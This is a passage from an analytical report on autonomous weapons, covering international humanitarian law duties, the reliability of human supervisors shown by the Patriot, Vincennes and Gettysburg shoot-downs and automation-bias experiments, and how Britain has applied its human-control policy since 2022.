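Even software that identified every object correctly could attack unlawfully. IHL allows attacks on objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying them offers a definite military advantage. A tank is military by nature. A hill may become a military objective because of its location, and a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it.

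The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a while and then returns to exclusively civilian use before the strike. Because the bus looks the same throughout, a munition programmed to attack it could identify it correctly and kill a busload of civilians. The 1 percent error rate would not include this mistake, because the software recognised the target it was programmed to find. A shorter search helps only a little, since the soldiers could get off a minute after launch.

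The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because their legal status is more stable and they are usually easier to distinguish from civilian objects. Additional Protocol I also requires that, in case of doubt, an object normally used for civilian purposes be presumed civilian. A munition has no good way to resolve that doubt when, for example, the status of a bus depends on who is inside.

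The restriction would put a force at a military disadvantage. Armies often move soldiers and supplies in ordinary vehicles, so an enemy could avoid autonomous weapons by using civilian lorries. The restriction would still allow a drone pilot to follow one of these lorries from a barracks and lock a weapon onto it. The force would mainly lose the ability to attack such vehicles when nobody could watch them, which is also when it would be least sure who was inside.

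The ICRC would limit targets to objects that are military by nature and also require that no civilians be present, because a radar parked next to a school is still military by nature.

### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I obliges attackers to call off or pause an attack once it becomes apparent that its target is civilian or specially protected, or that the civilian harm may be excessive. The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent. If a munition sends back no images, its commander may never learn that a bus has stopped beside the radar it was sent to destroy.

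On one reading, the duty to cancel an attack requires that someone be able to notice when it should be cancelled. The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues afterwards. It wants users to be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time, and says that a built-in safety feature does not by itself fulfil their duty to take precautions. The drafting history gives this reading some support. According to Sari, a 1973 commentary on the draft protocol explained that those who launch an attack had separate duties from those who plan it because the planners' observations might be partly wrong and circumstances might have changed profoundly. The separate duties would achieve little if attackers could avoid them by not checking for such changes.

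The duty to cancel an unlawful attack can also be read as binding attackers only when they can act. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, notes that some attacks, such as firing a field gun, cannot be cancelled once they have begun. Attackers must keep applying the law until launch and call off the attack if it has become unlawful. The ICRC describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel, which leaves room for this reading, although the word "feasible" does not appear in Article 57(2)(b).

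But Jensen also thinks that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack, using evidence it receives from outside or gathers itself. He expects states to test this during weapons reviews. So even a writer who denies that the law requires human judgement in targeting asks for more than limits on area and time. The Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting munition, partly meets his requirement because it automatically aborts if the radar stops transmitting, but a munition that senses only radar signals could not detect a bus and abort.

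Sari's paper is mainly about a related duty, in Article 57(2)(a), to do everything feasible to verify targets. He argues that attackers must verify the particular object they will hit, as well as the category it belongs to. If a munition will choose among several radars, the commander cannot complete this verification at launch because the particular target has not yet been chosen. The commander also cannot fully assess proportionality, which depends on where the chosen radar is and who is near it.

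Sari rejects the ICRC's view that people must complete the legal assessment before activation. He argues that this view would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. He would let a machine do any legal checks left after activation if it could do them well enough. People would have to do them when this was feasible and they were more reliable than the machine, unless the delay would eliminate nearly all of the military advantage.

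The ICRC has a reasonable answer for places such as an empty desert, but not for farmland with a village. If every radar the munition could find would be a lawful target, with no civilians near any of them, it hardly matters which one it strikes.

Sari's argument also poses a problem for Britain. If the target still needs checking after launch, limits on area and duration cannot check it, so without a supervisor the weapon must. Sari describes three ways it could respond. It can send information to a person, which takes time. It can assess proportionality itself, which he says current AI cannot do adequately. Or it can break off whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful. For a munition with no data link, breaking off seems the most practical option, and it closely resembles the abort criteria that Boardman and McNeish describe. However, it requires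 a sensor that can detect civilians and software that recognises them reliably.

### A ship, a radar and a town

A ship's gun is the easiest case for limits set in advance. The crew can restrict it to objects that approach very fast and very low, within a few kilometres, during an attack. Almost nothing civilian fits that description, so even a fairly high error rate would produce few mistakes. The treaty's rule for operations at sea is also less detailed. Quéguiner, in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, quotes Article 57(4), which requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, though he adds that customary law certainly requires more detailed measures.

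These parameters are enough under Britain's terms. The ICRC would also want the crew to be able to intervene, which is easy when they are on the same ship as the gun, but its proposal does not require them to approve each shot. Both sides should be more cautious if the crew sets the gun to fire at small boats. If 20 fishing boats passed every hour, the calculation would be much like the one for civilian vehicles.

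The long record of such guns is weaker evidence for the British premise than it seems. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Good results from a supervised gun do not show that parameters set in advance would have been enough without supervision.

Radar-hunting munitions are a harder case. The target is military by nature, and its own transmissions identify it. Sari considers the Harpy a conservative use of autonomy because the operator has already decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, and the munition applies that decision directly. Someone who accepts the British view could reasonably approve a short search of a small area after a recent check. On the ICRC's terms, the same launch could be acceptable in an empty desert if nobody could supervise the munition and it could reliably deactivate itself, but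 not in the earlier example, because of the village. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how certain a commander must be that no civilians are nearby.

Parameters work worst for attacks on people in a town. Suppose 2,000 people an hour walk through the area, and the software mistakes 1 percent of the civilians for fighters. If nearly all of them are civilians, it would wrongly select about ten people in 30 minutes. Reducing that number to 0.1, as in the example with vehicles, would require an error rate of about one in 10,000. Testers would also have to include people who were wounded or surrendering, who can look very different from one another. A cap of one attack would limit the deaths, but the person attacked might well be a civilian.

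The ICRC would ban such a weapon even with a supervisor. Britain's 2022 policy does not rule it out, but the government told the GGE that year that distinction requires the ability to observe, recognise and exercise situational judgement. Limits on area, time and the number of attacks cannot provide that ability, so on their own they appear not to meet Britain's requirement either. Jensen and Sari would leave open the possibility of such a weapon, but only if it could itself distinguish a fighter from a civilian or from a fighter who had just surrendered.

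## Whether human supervisors catch a weapon's mistakes

People who want real-time supervision assume that supervisors often notice a weapon's mistakes in time to stop them. The Ministry of Defence assumes that forces can sometimes do without supervisors. The best evidence on what supervisors add comes from air defence, where crews have supervised highly automated weapons for decades and official investigators have reconstructed some of the worst mistakes.

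### Two allied aircraft shot down in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew's screen marked an object heading straight for them as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and fired. The target was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, and both men aboard died.

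The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry. They had little information beyond what was on the screen. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio. They lacked the codes for one of the identification signals that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning to the aircrew. FlightGlobal reported that the Patriot operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

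The RAF board criticised the software and the training rather than singling out the crew. It found that the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide and so were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. It also found that the training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

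Control by parameters failed here because the target profile was too broad, and human supervision failed because the people who could have corrected the mistake had almost no independent information.

On 2 April another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier for an Iraqi missile. According to a Washington Post report on the official findings, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the battery notified an air-defence headquarters, where staff also marked the jet's path as a missile track, and a second battery made the same mistake. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. CBS had reported that operators' screens could show false missile tracks, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004).

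Adding supervisors helps only if they have separate evidence. If one supervisor misses 40 percent of errors, a second who is equally good and uses different information would cut that to 16 percent, but one who reads the same false track may catch nothing more.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for CBS 11 News, said the Army credited Patriot with destroying all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged. The other two of its eleven targets were allied jets, so nearly one in five was friendly.

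### USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system combines a ship's radar, computers and missiles. On 3 July 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reported that the ship's equipment had mostly given the crew correct data. The airliner was climbing steadily and sending a code that civilian aircraft use. But early in the flight, an operator had once picked up a different code, which the crew associated with F-14s. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had left. From then on, the air defence crew treated the airliner as a fighter.

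A sailor who tracked aircraft then repeatedly reported that the plane was descending towards the ship and speeding up, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats passed on the reports without checking the altitude on the console directly in front of him. The captain could not easily check for himself, because the large displays he relied on did not show altitude in real time.

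Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and had less than one minute left to decide once the aircraft came within ten miles. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his guns out of action.

Medical specialists suggested that "scenario fulfillment" had led the sailor to reject data that did not fit the attack he expected. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers another explanation. The computer had reassigned the airliner's track number to an American jet that was actually descending, so when someone asked about the old number, the answer correctly described the jet instead of the airliner. *The Vicennes incident* lists this mix-up as a possible cause.

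The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed that the Aegis radar on Vincennes gave its crew a better picture. He had not seen the Aegis display, and the Vincennes crew ignored what it showed.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official report does not support this. In that report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that no one had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis supplied an accurate altitude, and people decided what the aircraft was.

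### USS Gettysburg

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on the night of 21 December 2024. They fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier and hit one. Both of its aviators ejected and survived. The second missile missed the other jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

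USS Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the system that should have recognised friendly aircraft was malfunctioning, but the people on watch did not know. The data link between ships and aircraft had also been unreliable. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, the watch was changing, and some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

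Press accounts of the Navy's investigation give the time it took to intervene after the ship fired, but not how long the crew had before firing. A pilot radioed the ship to stop shooting. The officer in charge of the watch for the carrier group gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. Someone had the power to stop the attack, but supervisors need time to understand what is happening and then to use their veto.

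U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames the incident on too little joint training and a lack of cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they think something is wrong. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the carrier group. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failure contributed, but the passages TWZ quotes from the investigation list the faulty identification system and data link among the circumstances that made the decision to fire imprudent.

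### What a supervisor adds

The four accidents show how supervisors fail but not how often, because investigators study disasters and rarely record the times a supervisor got it right. Gettysburg's crew targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. On Vincennes, the adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but the captain waited because the ship had detected no signals typical of an F-14. If the crew had used the extra time to read the altitude correctly, there would have been no inquiry, and few people would know of the captain's caution.

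To judge whether a supervisor is worth having, a force needs to know what share of wrong engagements the supervisor stops and what share of valid ones. Suppose a weapon proposes 100 engagements, 10 of them wrong, and the supervisor stops 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 valid ones. The table compares this result with approving all 100 engagements and with stopping 15 at random.

| Supervisor | Wrong strikes | Valid strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
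|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Stops 15 at random | 8.5 | 76.5 | 10% |
| Stops 6 wrong and 9 valid | 4 | 81 | 4.7% |

The careful supervisor prevents six wrong strikes but also blocks nine valid ones. This is a good trade if the force can attack the nine targets the next day, but a terrible one if they are missiles heading for a ship. A supervisor who stops engagements at random reduces the number of strikes but not the proportion that are wrong. A supervisor who approves every strike only delays it and signs off on it.

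As the weapon improves, the supervisor blocks more valid strikes for each wrong one prevented. If only 10 in 1,000 proposed strikes are wrong, the same supervisor stops 6 of them along with 99 valid ones. That is 16.5 valid strikes blocked for each wrong one, up from 1.5. People may also check less carefully when a machine is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

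Supervision can also do harm if the force relies on it too much. Suppose commanders expect the supervisor to catch 60 percent of errors and therefore accept cheaper software that gets 25 of every 100 proposals wrong. The careful supervisor would still let 10 wrong strikes through, as many as the better software would cause with no supervision. If the supervisor then became tired and approved everything, all 25 would go through.

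### Experiments on bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In the largest experiment on military-style decisions, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each, and decided whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

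People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When an AI advised them, the predicted rate of changing answers was 20 percent for those who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with some background, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

The study offers weaker evidence of automation bias than its size suggests. Its main measure counts changed answers whether the advice was right or wrong, although changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Participants also had little reason to reject advice, because they were barely better than chance at the task. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would give 2.5.

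Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where careful checking could reveal the right answer, the cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

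Some of that wrong advice matched a mistake the person had already made. The cadets got 77 percent of practice rounds right and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the real rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice led a cadet to abandon a correct answer roughly one time in nine, and a member of the public roughly one time in three.

This result is encouraging for supporters of supervision, but the cadets were volunteers answering a 12-minute survey, not tired operators in combat. The public had taken the test three years earlier, before AI chatbots were widespread. The experiment also could not measure failures to act when the machine has raised no alarm, which are mostly how a supervisor who can only veto fails.

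Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which is about nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. The figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who therefore had nothing to change.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse results. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, though the participants did not know this. They could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded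 them beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment, with 135 participants, and 67.3 percent in the second, with 423. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Making the robot less humanlike barely reduced the reversals. People still changed their answer 65.1 percent of the time when a plain machine showed its disagreement in a text box.

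Holbrook and colleagues did not use soldiers or try to imitate real targeting. More importantly, their participants could not check the robot's advice, because the symbol was gone and they were only about 55 percent confident in their memory. Kahn and colleagues' cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. The two designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but together they suggest that people resist bad advice much better when they can see evidence for themselves. The Patriot crew with no link to headquarters were closer to Holbrook and colleagues' participants than to the cadets.

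*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found more scepticism. No participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. But people may not notice, or admit, that a machine has influenced them. They may also distrust a machine on ethics while accepting that it recognises aircraft better than they do.

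### Checks on targets in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10 percent of the names were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

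If the officers' account is right, the check could stop an attack on a woman the system had confused with a militant, but not an attack on a man who was on the list by mistake. In the earlier calculation, a supervisor who checked only the target's sex would approve all ten wrong strikes if all ten targets were men.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the officers did not check carelessly, but that would not show that the system of control worked. Lowering the confidence threshold puts more people on the list, including more by mistake. An officer who applied the threshold faithfully would approve those mistakes too, so the decisive human judgement would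 be the commander's choice of threshold.

Less is public about the war against Iran in 2026. US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and uses AI to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. Their account does not include how long commanders examined each target or how many they rejected. Without the number of rejections, outsiders cannot tell whether the review was careful or only a formality.

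Before the war, an American corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 presumably did work that software does faster and better, but some would have handled the same target at different stages and might have noticed an error. A force that removes them loses those informal checks without deciding to reduce supervision.

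### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The accidents only partly support this worry. In 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the operators, rather than Aegis, had been blamed for shooting down the airliner. A general censured the captain's adviser for not checking the altitude, but the Defense Secretary withdrew the censure. Crowe thought that Iran was mainly responsible and that the captain had acted reasonably.

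The adviser had real control, because he could have looked at the console in front of him. The Patriot crew had much less control, because they were working with a false symbol and missing codes and had been trained to trust the machine. The investigators largely recognised this.

Gettysburg is the most troubling case. The Navy relieved the captain the next month, and its investigators later concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. But they wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in the identification system affected other ships too, and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk. The captain could reasonably be held responsible for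 a poorly prepared watch team, but not for a software fault across the fleet.

A military can find someone to punish after almost any accident with a supervised weapon. To find out whether that person had control of the weapon, investigators have to ask what the person could see, how long they had to decide, and what would have happened to them if they had refused to fire.

### Training, displays, time and the right to refuse

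The cadets are the best evidence that training helps. They were still less likely than the public to follow wrong advice after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, background in AI, age and sex. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the young public sample. But the difference between the groups may come partly from the kind of person West Point admits.

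Training can also make supervision worse. Patriot crews learned to recognise generic threats, but not false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the 2003 accidents partly to an established organisational practice of relying on the automated settings. On Aegis ships, crews remained responsible for identifying aircraft, so they expected to question the system's information and add to it.

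Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in less than two weeks, while the two Aegis accidents came 36 years apart, and more than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the recent fighting. These figures do not show that the Navy's approach is safer, because the ships and batteries faced different threats in different airspace, and no one has published the number of friendly aircraft each could have shot down by mistake. The Navy's approach also allows a different kind of error. The Patriot crew believed a false missile symbol, whereas the Aegis crews mistook an airliner for a fighter and two friendly jets for cruise missiles. Telling crews to trust the machine less would not have helped on Vincennes, where the altitude reading was right.

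Better displays could address that problem. After the Vincennes inquiry, Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating crucial data from the rest. After the Tornado accident, the RAF commander who reviewed the findings wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Gettysburg's crew needed a similar warning, because "unknown" means much less when the system that recognises friends is broken. These recommendations follow closely from the causes of the accidents, but they do not come from trials.

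Another idea is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. But in their own study, participants had as long as they liked to commit to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed. Deciding first is unlikely to help people who have no basis for a decision.

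Extra time has the same limitation. A pause is worth the slower reaction mainly if a second sensor, a radio call or the target's own movement can settle the question before the pause ends. The Patriot crew would probably have benefited from waiting, because the Tornado was about to change course and give the computer new evidence. Holbrook and colleagues' participants would have learned nothing from more time to think about a missing symbol.

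Authority to refuse matters because doubts are useless unless someone voices them and acts on them. One officer on Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain of Sides reached the right conclusion but wasn't sure enough to broadcast it. A force could require an explicit order to fire whenever anyone on the team reports such a doubt, and protect people whose doubts turn out to be wrong. This would prevent some valid engagements, and no experiment described here measured how many wrong ones it would prevent.

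### What weak supervision means for each side

Evidence that supervisors miss mistakes partly supports the Ministry of Defence's argument. If a crew with under a minute and no independent information would approve nearly everything, removing the approval step reduces safety only slightly and may save the ship. But this evidence doesn't show that the weapon's parameters are safe without supervision. The RAF's inquiry found in 2004 that overly broad criteria contributed to the deaths of two British airmen. A force that drops the human check therefore needs parameters tight enough to be safe without it.

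Campaigners for meaningful human control can answer that these supervisors did not meet their standard. The supervisors lacked information, like the person at the fire button in Article 36's example, and ICRAC asked for full awareness of the situation and time to think. The cadets' results suggest that such conditions improve decisions. Someone who spends 20 seconds on a name could satisfy a treaty that only required a person to approve each attack, but a stricter standard would reduce the number of urgent engagements a force can supervise.

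The ICRC's combination of limits and supervision leaves the fewest wrong strikes in the example. If tighter limits cut the wrong proposals from 10 to 2 and a supervisor stops 60 percent of those, 0.8 wrong strikes remain on average, compared with 4 from supervision alone and 2 from limits alone. The gain depends on the two safeguards failing for different reasons. A supervisor who sees only the symbol produced by the weapon's criteria will usually miss the same mistakes as the criteria.

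These findings also complicate the argument from dignity, whatever the error rate. An officer who approves a name without examining the evidence has not made the informed and considered decision that Asaro asked for. To meet that requirement, a force would have to show that its officers sometimes reject names and that they have enough time and information to know when they should.

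## How Britain has applied its policy since 2022

In September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked the Ministry of Defence how it would develop "context appropriate human involvement" into operational guidance for officials and officers on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. Baroness Goldie's answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, gave no such guidance. She wrote that officials were still exploring how to put the policy into effect. For particular weapons, she pointed to the legal reviews that serving military lawyers carry out at the ministry's doctrine centre. The findings of these reviews feed into the instructions for using each system.

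Those instructions might set limits that can be checked. For a loitering munition, they could set a maximum search time or forbid its use near towns, and a commander who ignored them would clearly be breaking the rules. But the lawyers assess whether a weapon is lawful, and the ministry had based its standard on British values as well as the law. Somebody would still have to decide whether a lawful weapon had enough human involvement, and Goldie did not explain how.

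### The Lords inquiry and the government's response

A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. The committee found context-appropriate human control difficult to define. To set a minimum level of human involvement, officials would have to weigh the system's complexity and transparency, the operator's training, and where, when and for how long the system is deployed. The ministry's withdrawn 2017 doctrine had treated mission length as relevant, but the 2022 policy's page on weapons omitted it. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, one witness thought the British phrase might gain some acceptance and that working through its meaning could help.

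The committee also wanted official definitions. Its definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon system was close to the broad American and ICRC definitions, which are based on selecting and engaging targets. A "partially" autonomous system would have some autonomy in critical functions such as identification or engagement.

In February 2024 the ministry refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* gave two main reasons. The ministry feared that others would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's definitions described what a weapon could do and ignored the controls that people might apply to it, so a ban based on them could cover a system even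 if its users had prevented it from acting autonomously.

The first reason concerns negotiating tactics, not the accuracy of the definitions. The second is stronger, because Phalanx can fire automatically even when its crew has chosen another mode. But a definition need not lead to a ban. The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons and permits many of them. In September 2026 Britain also joined the consensus on the GGE's working characterisation, which also depends on what a system can do.

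The government's other answers were mixed:

| The committee's recommendation | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| Embed human control at every stage, especially in selecting and attacking targets | Committed to meaningful human control across a system's life, with controls that vary by weapon and use |
| Train operators to understand a system's limits and override it | Agreed, but said operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
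| Show Parliament that weapons reviews work, and set thresholds for reviewing learning weapons again | Said that "material changes" would call for a new review, but gave no thresholds |
| Reach swift agreement on an international instrument that prohibits non-compliant weapons | Said existing law was effective, and supported further work in the GGE |
| Avoid uses that could unintentionally raise the risk of escalation | Recognised the risk and described research and talks with other countries |
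| Lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command and control | Promised human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, and encouraged other nuclear states to do the same |
| Publish the ethics panel's papers and widen its remit to autonomous weapons | Promised to publish minutes, membership and terms of reference, and said the remit already covered such weapons |
| Publish annual spending on AI in defence | Said the figures were extremely hard to separate from wider programme costs |

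The response is more informative about human control than the 2022 policy. The ministry explained that the right type and timing of human involvement depend on the weapon's purpose, its physical and digital environment, the threat, and the risks posed by the weapon's behaviour. It said that an engagement at sea or a fast air-defence system might warrant more autonomy than an operation in a complex urban environment. This ranking is sensible, because a town contains many more people whom software could mistake for targets. But a commander could not use it to determine how much autonomy is too much in a town.

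The ministry also explained that "human involvement" covers every point at which authorised and suitably qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit a system's behaviour and effects. Almost any weapon has many such points, so a limit would have to specify which ones a given weapon must have.

The promise about nuclear weapons differs because it applies regardless of context. The ministry could reasonably say that a fixed rule is easier to write for a single momentous decision than for weapons ranging from ships' guns to drones. Still, the promise weakens any claim that fixed rules about human control are impossible to write.

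Some members of the committee were more worried about delay. In the April 2024 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), Lord Houghton asked the minister for reassurance that "undue caution" would not inhibit progress. He feared British defence was impoverished and therefore had to be clever and technically ambitious.

### What JSP 936 requires

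The ministry's main attempt to turn its principles into instructions is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936. It covers every defence project that includes AI, from weapons to office software. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

Each part of the ministry works with a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Under the cover note, organisations should identify the AI they use, are developing or intend to acquire, then plan how to apply the directive. The note lists ethical risk assessments and training as possible priorities. People who work with AI must have suitable qualifications and experience for their roles. Later chapters cover human-machine teams, testing, and assurance, which is the evidence that a system is fit for use.

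Someone with access could check much of this, such as whether an organisation has appointed its officer or completed a risk assessment. Every major organisation in the ministry had appointed an officer by late 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

It is hard to check whether a weapon has enough human control. The Ministry of Defence declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it believed compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepted that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly but thought this unlikely. It expected that developers could modify any system, or the larger system around it, to achieve meaningful human control.

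This approach suits the radar-hunting munition fairly well. The same weapon could be acceptable over an empty desert and unacceptable near a school, and adding a data link or shortening the search could change whether it is acceptable. The approach is less suited to weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed ban depends on what a weapon does, specifically whether a person's presence triggers it. A British team with an idea for such a weapon would find nothing in the policy that forbids it, and would have reason to look for a way to make it comply.

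The ministry also described the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. It expects teams that cannot yet meet a requirement to understand the risk and plan how to comply. That is reasonable for software that sorts invoices, but a team building a weapon would need to comply before anyone fired it. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical challenges of implementing the directive's requirements. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

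### Six ways to assess human control

Boardman and McNeish, the two researchers at the ministry's laboratory, offer something closer to a usable test. Their paper builds on six dimensions of human control developed by a NATO research team:

1. freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
2. the ability to change the system's behaviour, either in real time or by setting bounds in advance;
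3. enough time to decide and intervene;
4. an accurate understanding of the situation;
5. an understanding of the system's state and the reasons for its recommendations;
6. the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances.

A person can have more or less of each. In the earlier example, the commander has plenty of choice and time before launching the munition, and can set its area and duration. The commander may also understand the munition well, since it only compares radar signals with a stored list. The weak point is that the report on the radar is an hour old and the radar can move. The commander also cannot change anything after launch. A reconnaissance flight would improve the fourth dimension, and a data link would improve the second and perhaps the fourth.

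A reviewer could therefore use the list to explain what is wrong with a proposed launch and ask for a specific remedy. But the list sets no minimum standard for its six dimensions, so two reviewers could agree on every detail of the munition and still disagree about whether the commander had enough control. Officers also cannot just add up the dimensions, because an operator with a perfect video link but only half a second to use it has no real ability to intervene.

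Boardman and McNeish call this problem "nominal human control". It arises when people are present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame, without the time, understanding or power to affect the outcome. The idea gives "context-appropriate" a minimum standard that it otherwise lacks, but their paper is not official policy.

Their list of controls across a system's life also includes reassessing AI systems when a force connects them to a larger network, and giving staff a way to report a loss of human control. Both controls are highly relevant to Britain's largest targeting project.

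### The Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web is a planned set of connected digital services for finding and attacking targets. It will link sensors to "deciders", who choose a response, and to "effectors", such as missiles, aircraft or artillery. The ministry announced it in May 2025, pledged more than £1 billion, and promised a first version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. According to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from November 2026, the people running the initiative want British forces to be able to sense, decide and act by 2030 "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries".

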